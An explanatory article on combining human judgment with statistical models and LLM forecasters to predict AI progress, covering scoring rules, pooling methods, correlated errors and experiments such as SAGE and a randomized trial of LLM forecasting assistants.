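# Using human-machine forecasting to predict AI progress and its effects

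## What human-machine forecasting is

Human-machine forecasting combines people's judgment with statistical models or AI systems to estimate the probability of future events. Forecasters developed it on questions about geopolitics, economics and disease, many of which can be answered within months. They now use the same methods to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt them, and what effects they will have.

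METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a time horizon for each system. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a given success rate. On April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. One forecasting question that spring was how long the record would be at the end of the year.

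A panel forecast is made by asking people. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the superforecasters and 3 among the public.

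A trend model is a curve fitted to past measurements and extended into the future. Someone has to choose the curve, but no one has to form an opinion about the next AI model. Suppose the curve starts at 1.5 hours on April 20 and doubles at a steady pace. With a doubling time of seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours on December 31, which was also the median expert forecast. With a doubling time of four months, it reaches about 6.4 hours.

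An LLM forecaster is a large language model, usually with search and a fixed procedure, that outputs probabilities. It could answer a yes-or-no question such as whether METR will report an 80% horizon of four hours or more by December 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, Cassi, which breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for recent material and filters out what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another LLM reviews their reasoning and decides on a final probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8.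 A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts roughly agree, but their accuracy will stay unknown until 2040.

The METR question could be partly checked much sooner. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR placed a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on its chart. Barring a revision, the public's median forecast was already too low. The experts' median had not yet been exceeded, but more than seven months remained.

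### The terms, and how to score a forecast

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. Deciding the answer by that rule is called resolution. On Manifold, a site where people trade on such questions, one market is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The index is a single number that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The market resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI has reported as of December 31. Of the eight score ranges, traders give 170 to 175 the highest probability, 29%. If Epoch AI changes its method, whoever resolves the market may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

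AI questions need that clause. At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' persuasion risk from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so we can't know whether 40% was a good forecast.

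Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The difficulty is deciding which kind of event to count. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of someone considering founding a startup, who could use the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends and acquaintances. These rates will differ, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

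Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about four in five of them happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if the answer to one in five questions in a set turns out to be "yes", a person who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated.

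The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% or hedging down to 60% raises the expected score to 0.20, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

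The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes confident errors heavily. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for people and for bots, once asked whether its own bots would reach a certain rank in one of its Quarterly Cups. The bots were then in 277th and 299th place. The professional forecasters looked up those ranks, expected them to stay about the same, and gave a probability of 0.7%. The competing LLM forecasters failed to find the current ranks, were optimistic about AI progress in general, and gave 81%. The bots did reach the rank, so the professionals scored 0.986 and the LLM forecasters scored 0.036, even though the professionals had done better research. A single question is very weak evidence of skill, so people who compare forecasters want results from many questions.

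*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses "superforecaster" for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Both selected people for their skill at forecasting geopolitics. Whether that skill carries over to AI is an open question, which the label tends to obscure.

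### Three ways to combine people and machines

A hybrid forecast draws on both human judgment and the output of a model or AI system. In the simplest arrangement, a person consults the machine's output, which she is free to ignore, and then makes the forecast herself. For example, a panelist might look at METR's trend line, or ask an LLM for arguments and base rates, before choosing a number. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested a version in which people consulted LLM assistants while they forecast.

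The machine can also produce the forecast first, with a person then adjusting it. An analyst might raise the curve's estimate of 3.4 hours because she has heard that a laboratory is about to release a much stronger model. Businesses have worked like this for decades. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 240 US corporations in which 11% used forecasting software, and 60% of those routinely changed its output by judgment. The 60% is weak evidence because it represents only about sixteen firms. Adjustment makes sense when the person knows something that the data do not contain, but it does harm when she sees patterns in noise.

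The remaining arrangement is pooling, which combines several probabilities into one by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is an average, which Zellner and colleagues list as "50% model + 50% manager". If the panel's forecast is 60% and the model's is 80%, the pooled forecast is 70%. Giving more weight to the source with the better record could improve the forecast, but only if there is a record. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes how SAGE, a hybrid system for geopolitical questions, faced this "cold-start problem". With each new type of question, it was unclear whether people or models would forecast better, and SAGE had to produce good forecasts before there was data to settle the matter. Forecasts about AI often face the same problem.

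Pooling also works best when the sources' errors are independent. If an LLM reads a panel's published median before forecasting, averaging its forecast with that median adds less information than it seems to.

Real systems mix these arrangements. The influenza model in *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) uses people's predictions of when the season will peak, and how high, as data alongside hospital counts. It could then forecast influenza in US states that no human forecaster had looked at.

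### Four classes of question about AI

Questions about AI differ greatly in how soon they resolve and how much relevant history forecasters can use, so it helps to sort them into questions about capabilities, deployment, effects and catastrophe.

Capability questions cover benchmark scores and time horizons. They are among the easiest to resolve because developers and outside evaluators publish results with every major model, so a question with a one-year deadline nearly always gets an answer. But the past data are recent and contain sudden jumps. When AI Digest's survey covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2%. A single new model, OpenAI's o3, then raised it to 24%, so a trend line drawn before that announcement would have looked very different from one drawn after it.

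Deployment questions ask about revenue, investment and use. Companies and statistical offices report such figures every quarter or every year, so the questions resolve at a decent rate, but the series are short and the starting values can be soft. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. The survey had shown the panelists a current value of 2%. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. So the experts were predicting either a ninefold rise or a bit more than a fourfold one, depending on which draft one trusts. Some deployment questions have no history to speak of. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes one on when three companies with at most five full-time employees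 each will report valuations of $10 billion or more. (The median expert gave even odds by the end of 2032.)

AI's effects include changes to jobs and economic growth, and harm from misuse and accidents. Economic questions have the longest data series but are still hard to resolve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts from five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0% from official and private forecasters. Growth figures come out every quarter, but if growth reaches 2.5%, they won't show how much of the extra half point came from AI.

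No statistics measure misuse and accidents the way the national accounts measure the economy, so question writers use proxies. AI Digest used OpenAI's ratings of its own models, so the answers depended on the company's judgment and documentation. Epoch AI suspects that the survey's respondents did worse on real-world impacts than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

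Forecasting questions about AI also cover catastrophes, such as whether an AI system will cause a disaster that kills more than 5% of humanity, or whether AI will permanently disempower people. Neither has happened before, and Sempere points out that these questions don't resolve until it is already too late. Nobody can therefore calculate a Brier score for the forecasts in time for it to be useful. In AI Digest's survey, three quarters of people gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

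Even when a rare event happens about as often as forecast, it does little to show which forecaster was right. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% has a Brier score of 0.0196 over the 50 years, only slightly better than the 0.0200 of the forecaster who said 0%.

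### Few data points and long waits

All four classes share two difficulties. The first is that there are few comparable data points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a general-purpose test in which software generates 250 questions a round from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots in a given 30 days than its average over the past year. AI Digest's survey for 2025, by contrast, had eleven questions, ten of which resolved. Five of those ten were about benchmarks whose scores, Epoch AI notes, tend to move together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. A forecaster who guessed right about that ability would look good on all five questions. Such a record makes it hard to tell whether anyone is skilled, or how much weight to give people relative to models.

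The other difficulty is that long-range forecasts can take decades to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a median year of 2050. Someone trying to get better at this kind of forecast can check at most one answer against reality in a career. Practice on short-range questions may also teach the wrong habits. Sempere observes that "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule when forecasting the next three months but may be a bad one over twenty years.

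LLM forecasters have both problems too. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. Its writer, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what the systems are good at. That may well be right, but anyone who disliked the forecasts would say the same, and there is no track record on such questions to show whether it is.

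### From tournaments to LLM forecasters

The field began as an attempt to make US intelligence reports more useful. In IARPA's forecasting tournament, which started around 2010, large numbers of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and the most accurate became known as superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues cite follow-up work in which their advantage lasted over several years, so it was not all luck.

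IARPA next ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition, for which researchers built SAGE and other systems that combined volunteers with machines. At the time, the machines used statistical methods, such as models that extend a time series from its past values. These methods could forecast an oil price or a count of riots, but they couldn't help with questions that required reading the news.

Large language models with a search engine could read the news, but at first they forecast poorly. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, found that they did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. Meanwhile, Metaculus opened a $120,000 series of tournaments to compare bots with the best human forecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several systems had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, though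 Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat the bots in its tournaments.

Human forecasting is also getting harder to separate from machine forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the matter. But if he is right, many of the "human" forecasts in recent comparisons are already hybrids.

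## Reviews: when people, models or both forecast best

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The formulas almost always matched or beat the clinicians. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the decades of comparisons that followed, in which formulas also did well at predicting academic success and cancer survival. But one meta-analysis across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance found that their advantage was small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

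Most of these studies compared people with formulas and didn't test combinations of the two. The formulas could also be fitted to many similar cases, which forecasters of AI progress don't have.

### Neither people nor models always win

Zellner and colleagues covered many more fields. In June 2018 they searched Google Scholar for "forecasting", which returned about 2.7 million results, and used related searches to identify the main applications and methods. They then went to the journals that appeared most often and judged relevance from abstracts and conclusions. They started with about 200 sources and ended with 288. They did not combine the results statistically, so the survey has no overall figure for how much hybrids improve on people or models alone. Three of the four authors (Abbas, Budescu and Galstyan) also co-wrote the paper on SAGE, the hybrid system for geopolitical questions,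 so they had some stake in hybrids doing well.

Their main finding is that whether people or models forecast better depends on the amount and quality of the data and on what the data leave out. People tend to forecast better when data are sparse or when they know something relevant that the data don't contain, while models tend to do better when there is little context to know. In an experiment by Yaniv and Hogarth, which the survey cites, the most accurate forecasts combined a statistical base rate with people's judgment of the particular case.

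Zellner and colleagues sort the research into four areas. The first is the choice of quantitative model, where several forecasting competitions found that sophisticated models did not necessarily beat simple ones. The second is how people and models interact, including whether people trust a model's output and how they change it. The third is how to train and reward human forecasters. Studies of this have had mixed results, and few cover how to train people to use models. The fourth is how to combine several forecasts into one. Each area has a large literature, but researchers have studied the connections between them much less. For example, the best way to combine forecasts may depend on how the organisers reward the forecasters.

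The survey also describes a rough procedure, from an earlier review by Lawrence and colleagues, for dividing the work. If historical data exist, a quantitative model analyses them, and a person then makes the forecast using the model's output and their own knowledge of the context. If not, the person forecasts without a model.

Under this procedure, forecasters would start with a curve fitted to past data when predicting next year's METR time horizon, but would use human judgment instead when predicting whether AI will permanently disempower people. The procedure predates LLM forecasters, which can produce a forecast even without a data series, so it doesn't cover how much to trust such a forecast.

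A newer review, *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, similarly concludes that current AI does well on structured tasks with plenty of data and underperforms where data are sparse or the situation is complex and uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises earlier empirical work the same way, and says people remain essential in rare or unexpected situations. AI systems' strong results on ForecastBench are consistent with this, because many of its questions come from public data series. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* also finds that human-machine hybrids often improve accuracy. It lists three gaps in the research: how much people should trust the machine, how to handle correlated forecasts, and how people and machines can keep learning from each other.

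### What geopolitics adds

Forecasting AI progress is more like forecasting in geopolitics than in medicine. Mellers and colleagues point out that a psychiatrist can draw on records of thousands of patients, but an analyst has only one Syrian civil war to observe. She can compare it with earlier civil wars, but these are few and differ from one another. The outcomes are also hard to classify, since experts still disagree about whether Syria's uneasy truces count as an end to hostilities.

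In IARPA's forecasting tournament, algorithms were useful mostly for processing human forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won in each of the tournament's four years. It had no statistical forecasts for most questions. It recruited and trained volunteers, put some of them in teams, and used algorithms to combine their probabilities.

The researchers later used a statistical model to work out why these steps had helped. A forecaster can improve by having less bias, more information, or less random scatter (noise) in their forecasts. More than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reduced noise. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training to reduce bias and elite teams to find more information. The result is encouraging for pooling, which is an easy way to reduce noise, but less so for questions on which everyone is biased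 in the same direction.

Mellers and colleagues also list successful hybrids, but these were judged against different baselines. A hybrid for predicting the results of clinical trials, including trials of COVID-19 treatments, beat the statistical model alone, while SAGE beat people alone. To justify the extra work, a hybrid should beat the better of its components, and some did. For catalogue sales and coupon redemptions, the average of a model's forecast and the managers' forecast was more accurate than either. For the six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2012, a combination of polls, experts, models and a betting market beat each type of input, though six elections is a small sample.

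### Turning several forecasts into one

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 40%. A simple average gives 65%.

Another rule averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds, p/(1 − p). Forecasts of 90% and 40% have odds of 9 and about 0.67, and log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. These log-odds average to 0.90, which converts back to 71%. The result is higher than the simple average of 65% because a given change in probability changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100%. Going from 90% to 99% changes them more than six times as much as going from 50% to 59%, so confident forecasts affect the result more.

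Forecasters sometimes also extremize, which means moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. Multiplying the average log-odds of 0.90 by 1.5 gives 1.34, or 79%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Average the log-odds | 71% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Average the log-odds, then multiply by 1.5 | 79% | 0.04 | 0.62 |

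Lower Brier scores are better, so the boldest rule scores best if the event happens and much worse than the others if it doesn't. Only results over many questions can show which rule to use.

The choice of averaging method matters a great deal for rare events. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives about 5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1%. If one forecaster says exactly 0%, a log-odds average becomes 0% whatever the others think. Zellner and colleagues note that analysts can replace the zero with an arbitrarily small number, but then the answer depends on the number they pick.

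Extremizing pushes a combined forecast beyond what the individual forecasters said, which can be justified when they have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, see different and independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would be at about 84%. If the two had read the same article, 70% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake.

The Good Judgment Project's results fit this account. When many people forecast alone, heavy extremizing gave the best accuracy (Mellers and colleagues give the example of turning 70% into 90%). Teams of about 15 people had less information in total and shared more of it, so their forecasts needed less extremizing. Teams of superforecasters shared so much that their forecasts needed none.

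Mellers and colleagues warn that extremizing can be harmful when a few huge events dominate and the historical base rate understates their risk. This danger applies to questions about AI catastrophe. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 turns a 2% forecast into 0.3%, but the evidence that this rule improves forecasts comes from ordinary political events.

### Why shared errors matter

Averaging forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. When two forecasters predict a number, such as the year-end time horizon, each one's error has some variance, and the two errors have some correlation r. If both variances equal V, the error of the average has variance (V + V + 2rV)/4, or V × (1 + r)/2.

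If the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their forecasts halves the error variance. If r is 0.8, 90% of the variance remains, and if r is 1, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Averaging helps most when r is negative, meaning one forecaster tends to be too high when the other is too low. If r is −0.5, only a quarter of the variance remains.

Adding more people doesn't solve the problem. With n forecasters, the remaining share of one person's error variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which approaches r as the crowd grows. If r is 0.6, about 60% remains even with a hundred people.

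Now suppose someone averages that crowd's forecast half and half with the forecast of a machine that is no better than any one person. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the people's, the remaining share falls from 60% to 40%. If its errors instead have a correlation of 0.6 with each person's, the share rises from 60% to 70%. So a mediocre machine can improve a crowd's forecast if its errors are different enough from the people's.

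*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of a method for combining people's decisions with a machine's. The hybrid could beat both the human majority and the machine over a wider range of accuracies when people's decisions resembled each other's but not the machine's. It never beat both when people's decisions were independent of each other but closely resembled the machine's, a case the paper considers highly unlikely.

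Organisers can sometimes make forecasters' errors less alike by having them compete to be the most accurate. Competitors have a reason to misreport what they believe, because repeating the consensus won't make them stand out. Work that Zellner and colleagues cite found that this can improve the pooled forecast, because competitors give more weight to what only they know. The best reward for getting an honest forecast from one person can therefore differ from the best reward for getting a good average.

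### Weighting by track record

An equal average of forecasts can be less accurate than the best forecaster in it. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 1, another's have a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The equal average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first forecaster alone. Giving the second forecaster a weight of 20% would reduce the variance to 0.8, but it is hard to know the right weights.

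Budescu and Chen's contribution-weighted model measures how much each person adds to the pool by comparing the average forecast's score with and without them. Say three people forecast 80%, 70% and 30%, and the event happens. Their average is 60%, with a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Without the first person, the average would have been 50% and the score 0.25, so she improved the pool by 0.09. Without the third person, the average would have been 75% and the score 0.06, so he made the pool worse. The method averages these contributions over many questions, drops anyone whose average is negative and weights the rest by their contributions. This gives more weight to people who are right when others are wrong, which partly deals with shared errors as well. Studies found the method more accurate than simple averaging, although Budescu also co-wrote the survey that recommends it.

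All of this needs a record of past forecasts. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that the Good Judgment Project had over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had only ten resolved questions.

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is truly better than another's by 0.03, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse forecaster would be ahead about a third of the time after ten independent questions, but almost never after 500. AI Digest's ten questions are even weaker evidence of who forecasts better than ten independent ones would be, because half of them were closely related.

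This helps explain why both reviews find simple averages so hard to beat, since a simple average has no weights to get wrong. Mellers and colleagues do describe a way to find good forecasters before any question resolves, by looking for the people whose forecasts are closest to the crowd's average. In several studies these people were among the most accurate. The risk in forecasting AI is that if most of the crowd is making the same mistake, this method will pick out people who share it.

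### When people ignore the model, or change its answer

When a person makes the final forecast in a human-machine hybrid, the result depends on how they treat the machine's forecast. In *Predicting the future with humans and AI*, Mellers, Lu and McCoy report that resistance to algorithms is widespread despite the algorithms' good record, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser after seeing either make a mistake. Most then declined to use the algorithm, but they were more willing if they could modify its output slightly. In apparent contrast, Logg and colleagues found that most people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human expert's when estimating things such as the popularity of songs.

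The results conflict less than they seem to, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail. The preference for algorithms that Logg found was also weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and when they knew about forecasting. A panel of AI experts or superforecasters may therefore rely too little on a trend model, since its members know a lot about forecasting or AI, have their own views, and have probably seen trend models fail.

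If people do use the model, they often change its answer. Some studies found that these adjustments made forecasts worse, mostly because people saw patterns in random noise. Fildes and colleagues attributed the harm more to optimism, and to small adjustments that people made so that the forecast would feel like their own. They tested several remedies on their data, and each improved accuracy significantly. One was to average the model's forecast with the manager's, and another was to ignore adjustments of less than 20%. If a trend model gives a year-end time horizon of 3.4 hours, a forecaster following the second rule would keep 3.4 unless their own answer was below about 2.7 hours or above about 4.1.

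A third remedy was to avoid adjustments in the wrong direction. This is hard to do because nobody knows the right direction until the question resolves, but a forecaster can at least check whether her past adjustments have mostly gone one way.

LLMs seem to have made the problem worse in one respect, because they can write a fluent argument for whatever the user already thinks. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) paired people with AI and compared their forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Most people either deferred to the model and did about as well as it did, or used it to confirm an existing guess and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market. They stood out more for curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take other perspectives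 than for cognitive ability. This is a pilot study by a single researcher, so its findings, especially those about personality, need replication.

### Does AI progress meet the conditions?

A group of forecasting experts thought hybrids were the most important method to pursue for predicting AI progress. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed them using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. The participants rated 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

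Hybrid methods scored 4.52 for importance, the highest of any method. They scored 3.78 for feasibility, lower than sixteen other methods. The paper calls this above average, but the average in its table is 3.88.

These ratings are weak evidence because only six people rated the importance of hybrids and only five rated their feasibility. The runner-up, identifying clear and effective forecasting targets, scored 4.29 for importance, and with so few responses the difference could easily be chance. The participants were also rating research priorities, before anyone had shown that hybrids forecast AI well. The paper recommends starting research on hybrids with Gruetzemacher (2019), *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, which the paper's own lead author wrote.

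A better guide is whether AI progress meets the conditions under which people, models and pools have done well elsewhere.

Statistical models need a long series of data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the example of Russell and Norvig, who used thirty years of chess ratings to forecast two years ahead. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's forecasters often have a few years of data and want to look ten or twenty years ahead.

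Models also need the process behind the data to stay stable. Chess ratings measured the same skill throughout, but benchmarks for language models are often replaced. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which measure to extrapolate. A language model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but nobody knows quite what a given error implies for the tasks the model will be able to do. Performance on the tasks themselves is easier to interpret but much less smooth. So the series that are easiest to extend can be the least useful to a decision-maker. People might notice that the process is changing before the change shows up in the data, which is the best argument for keeping them involved.

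Pooling works only if forecasters' errors are reasonably independent, but forecasters of AI progress often share sources. They read the same announcements and look at the same METR chart. Sometimes the organisers introduce a shared error. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may have done this by showing its members a figure for AI-assisted work hours that now looks too low. If the figure skewed their forecasts, it would have pushed many of them in the same direction, and averaging would not have removed the error.

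LLM forecasters could help if they make different mistakes from people. But they may make the same ones, because they learn from what people write, search the same web, and increasingly help human forecasters with their research. Organisers can protect some independence by collecting human forecasts before showing anyone the machine's, and by keeping the panel's median forecast out of the machine's search results. They should also measure how correlated human and machine errors are on resolved questions, since the value of adding a machine depends heavily on this.

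Weighting forecasts and training forecasters both require fast feedback. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. Many questions about AI capabilities and deployment resolve that quickly, so forecasters can learn from the results and organisers can use them to set weights, but long-range questions resolve too slowly for either.

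The tournament's organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Even a long record on such questions is weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk. Participants in the Delphi study rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important research question, at 4.62. They gave the lowest feasibility score, 2.13, to finding out how effective long-term forecasts of AI can be.

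## Experiments that combine people and machines

SAGE's main test ran from April to November 2019, in the second trial of IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. A total of 1,085 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk made forecasts on 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November. Of these people, 547 used SAGE, and the other 538 formed a control group. The control group used a different platform, run by a separate team, that had no charts or machine forecasts.

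### Showing people a model's forecast

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* describes an experiment that randomly divided SAGE's users into three groups. The first group saw news articles and a chart of past values. The second also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method for extending a data series. To test whether more control would reduce algorithm aversion, the researchers also let the third group switch models or change the models' settings, but users rarely did either. Only 177 of the 398 questions had charts and ARIMA forecasts.

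SAGE then pooled human forecasts with model forecasts. It kept the most recent 40% of human forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who had good records, who updated often in small steps, or who wrote longer explanations. In the best version, one model forecast counted as much as forecasts from eight average forecasters on questions with a data series, and from four on other questions, where the models were cruder. The models therefore had the most influence when few people had answered.

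Each side could enter 40 official versions of its pooled forecast. SAGE's best version had a Brier score of 0.3065 and the control group's best had 0.3398, so SAGE's was about 10% lower, which is better. (The competition added up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25.)

The machines' direct contribution to this gain was small. The researchers reran the pooling with different sets of forecasts. SAGE's method of pooling people's forecasts, applied to the control group, produced about 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought this to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%.

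Some of the 97% may still be due to the models, since many of SAGE's users had seen a model's forecast. But that step also roughly doubled the number of people, because SAGE's best version used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own users. The headline result is weak evidence that the models helped, because it compares 1,085 people plus models with 538 people.

The comparison is cleaner on questions that SAGE's strongest model could forecast. On these, the pooled forecasts of people who saw model forecasts had Brier scores 6% lower than those of people who didn't. Adding the models to the pool improved scores by 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

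The average user who saw a model's forecasts did slightly worse than the average person in the control group. The researchers concluded that the forecasts helped skilled forecasters, because the top quarter of users who saw ARIMA forecasts outscored the top quarter of the control group. But scores in the ARIMA group were also more spread out. The top quarter would also score higher if the model's forecasts helped some people and misled others more or less at random, regardless of their skill.

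SAGE's accuracy differed consistently only by question format, not by topic, region or duration. It was highest on yes-or-no questions and lowest on questions with several answers in no natural order. The researchers also looked for features that would show in advance whether people or models would forecast a question better, but found no clear ones. Even with months of results, their best attempt to predict which would do better was only somewhat more accurate than chance. This suggests it would be hard to decide which questions about AI to give to a trend model and which to give to a panel.

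The models helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers removed random users from the data, pooled forecasts that included the models lost less accuracy than those that didn't. This may be the more useful result for forecasting AI, where a small panel of experts may have to answer dozens of questions.

### Giving people an LLM assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* reports a randomized trial of assistants that could discuss forecasts with users, whereas SAGE's models could only give them numbers. On November 21, 2023, participants from the research platform Prolific answered six numerical questions that would resolve at the end of December. They forecast a US stock index, migrant arrivals across the Mediterranean, commercial flights, the ruble's exchange rate, the computing power of the bitcoin network, and the number of AI papers posted to the preprint site arXiv.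 After exclusions, 991 people remained.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots and required them to send it at least one message. The good assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster by starting from base rates and stating its uncertainty. The deliberately poor assistant used the same model but had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

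Average errors were 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the poor one. The difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant. This is strange, because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was further from the truth on all six questions.

The bitcoin question seems to be responsible. People had to forecast the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power that runs to very large numbers, but some seem to have given bitcoin's price in dollars instead. Users of the poor assistant made this mistake less often and gave far higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without the bitcoin question, errors were 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the poor one, and the difference between the two assistants became statistically significant.

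The table shows the average person's error and the error of each group's median forecast. The researchers scaled the errors to average them across questions, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average person, all six questions | Average person, without bitcoin | Group median, all six questions | Group median, without bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
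| Poor | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Excluding the bitcoin question, the poor assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. A likely explanation is that even a bad assistant steers people away from wild guesses. Wild guesses have little effect on the median, so removing them barely improves it, but the median becomes less accurate if the assistant pushes everyone in the same wrong direction. The poor assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions.

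If every member of a panel forecasting AI progress uses the same LLM, individual forecasts could therefore improve while the panel's median gets worse. The trial doesn't show that this usually happens. The good assistant didn't make the median worse, and the poor one improved it when the bitcoin question was included.

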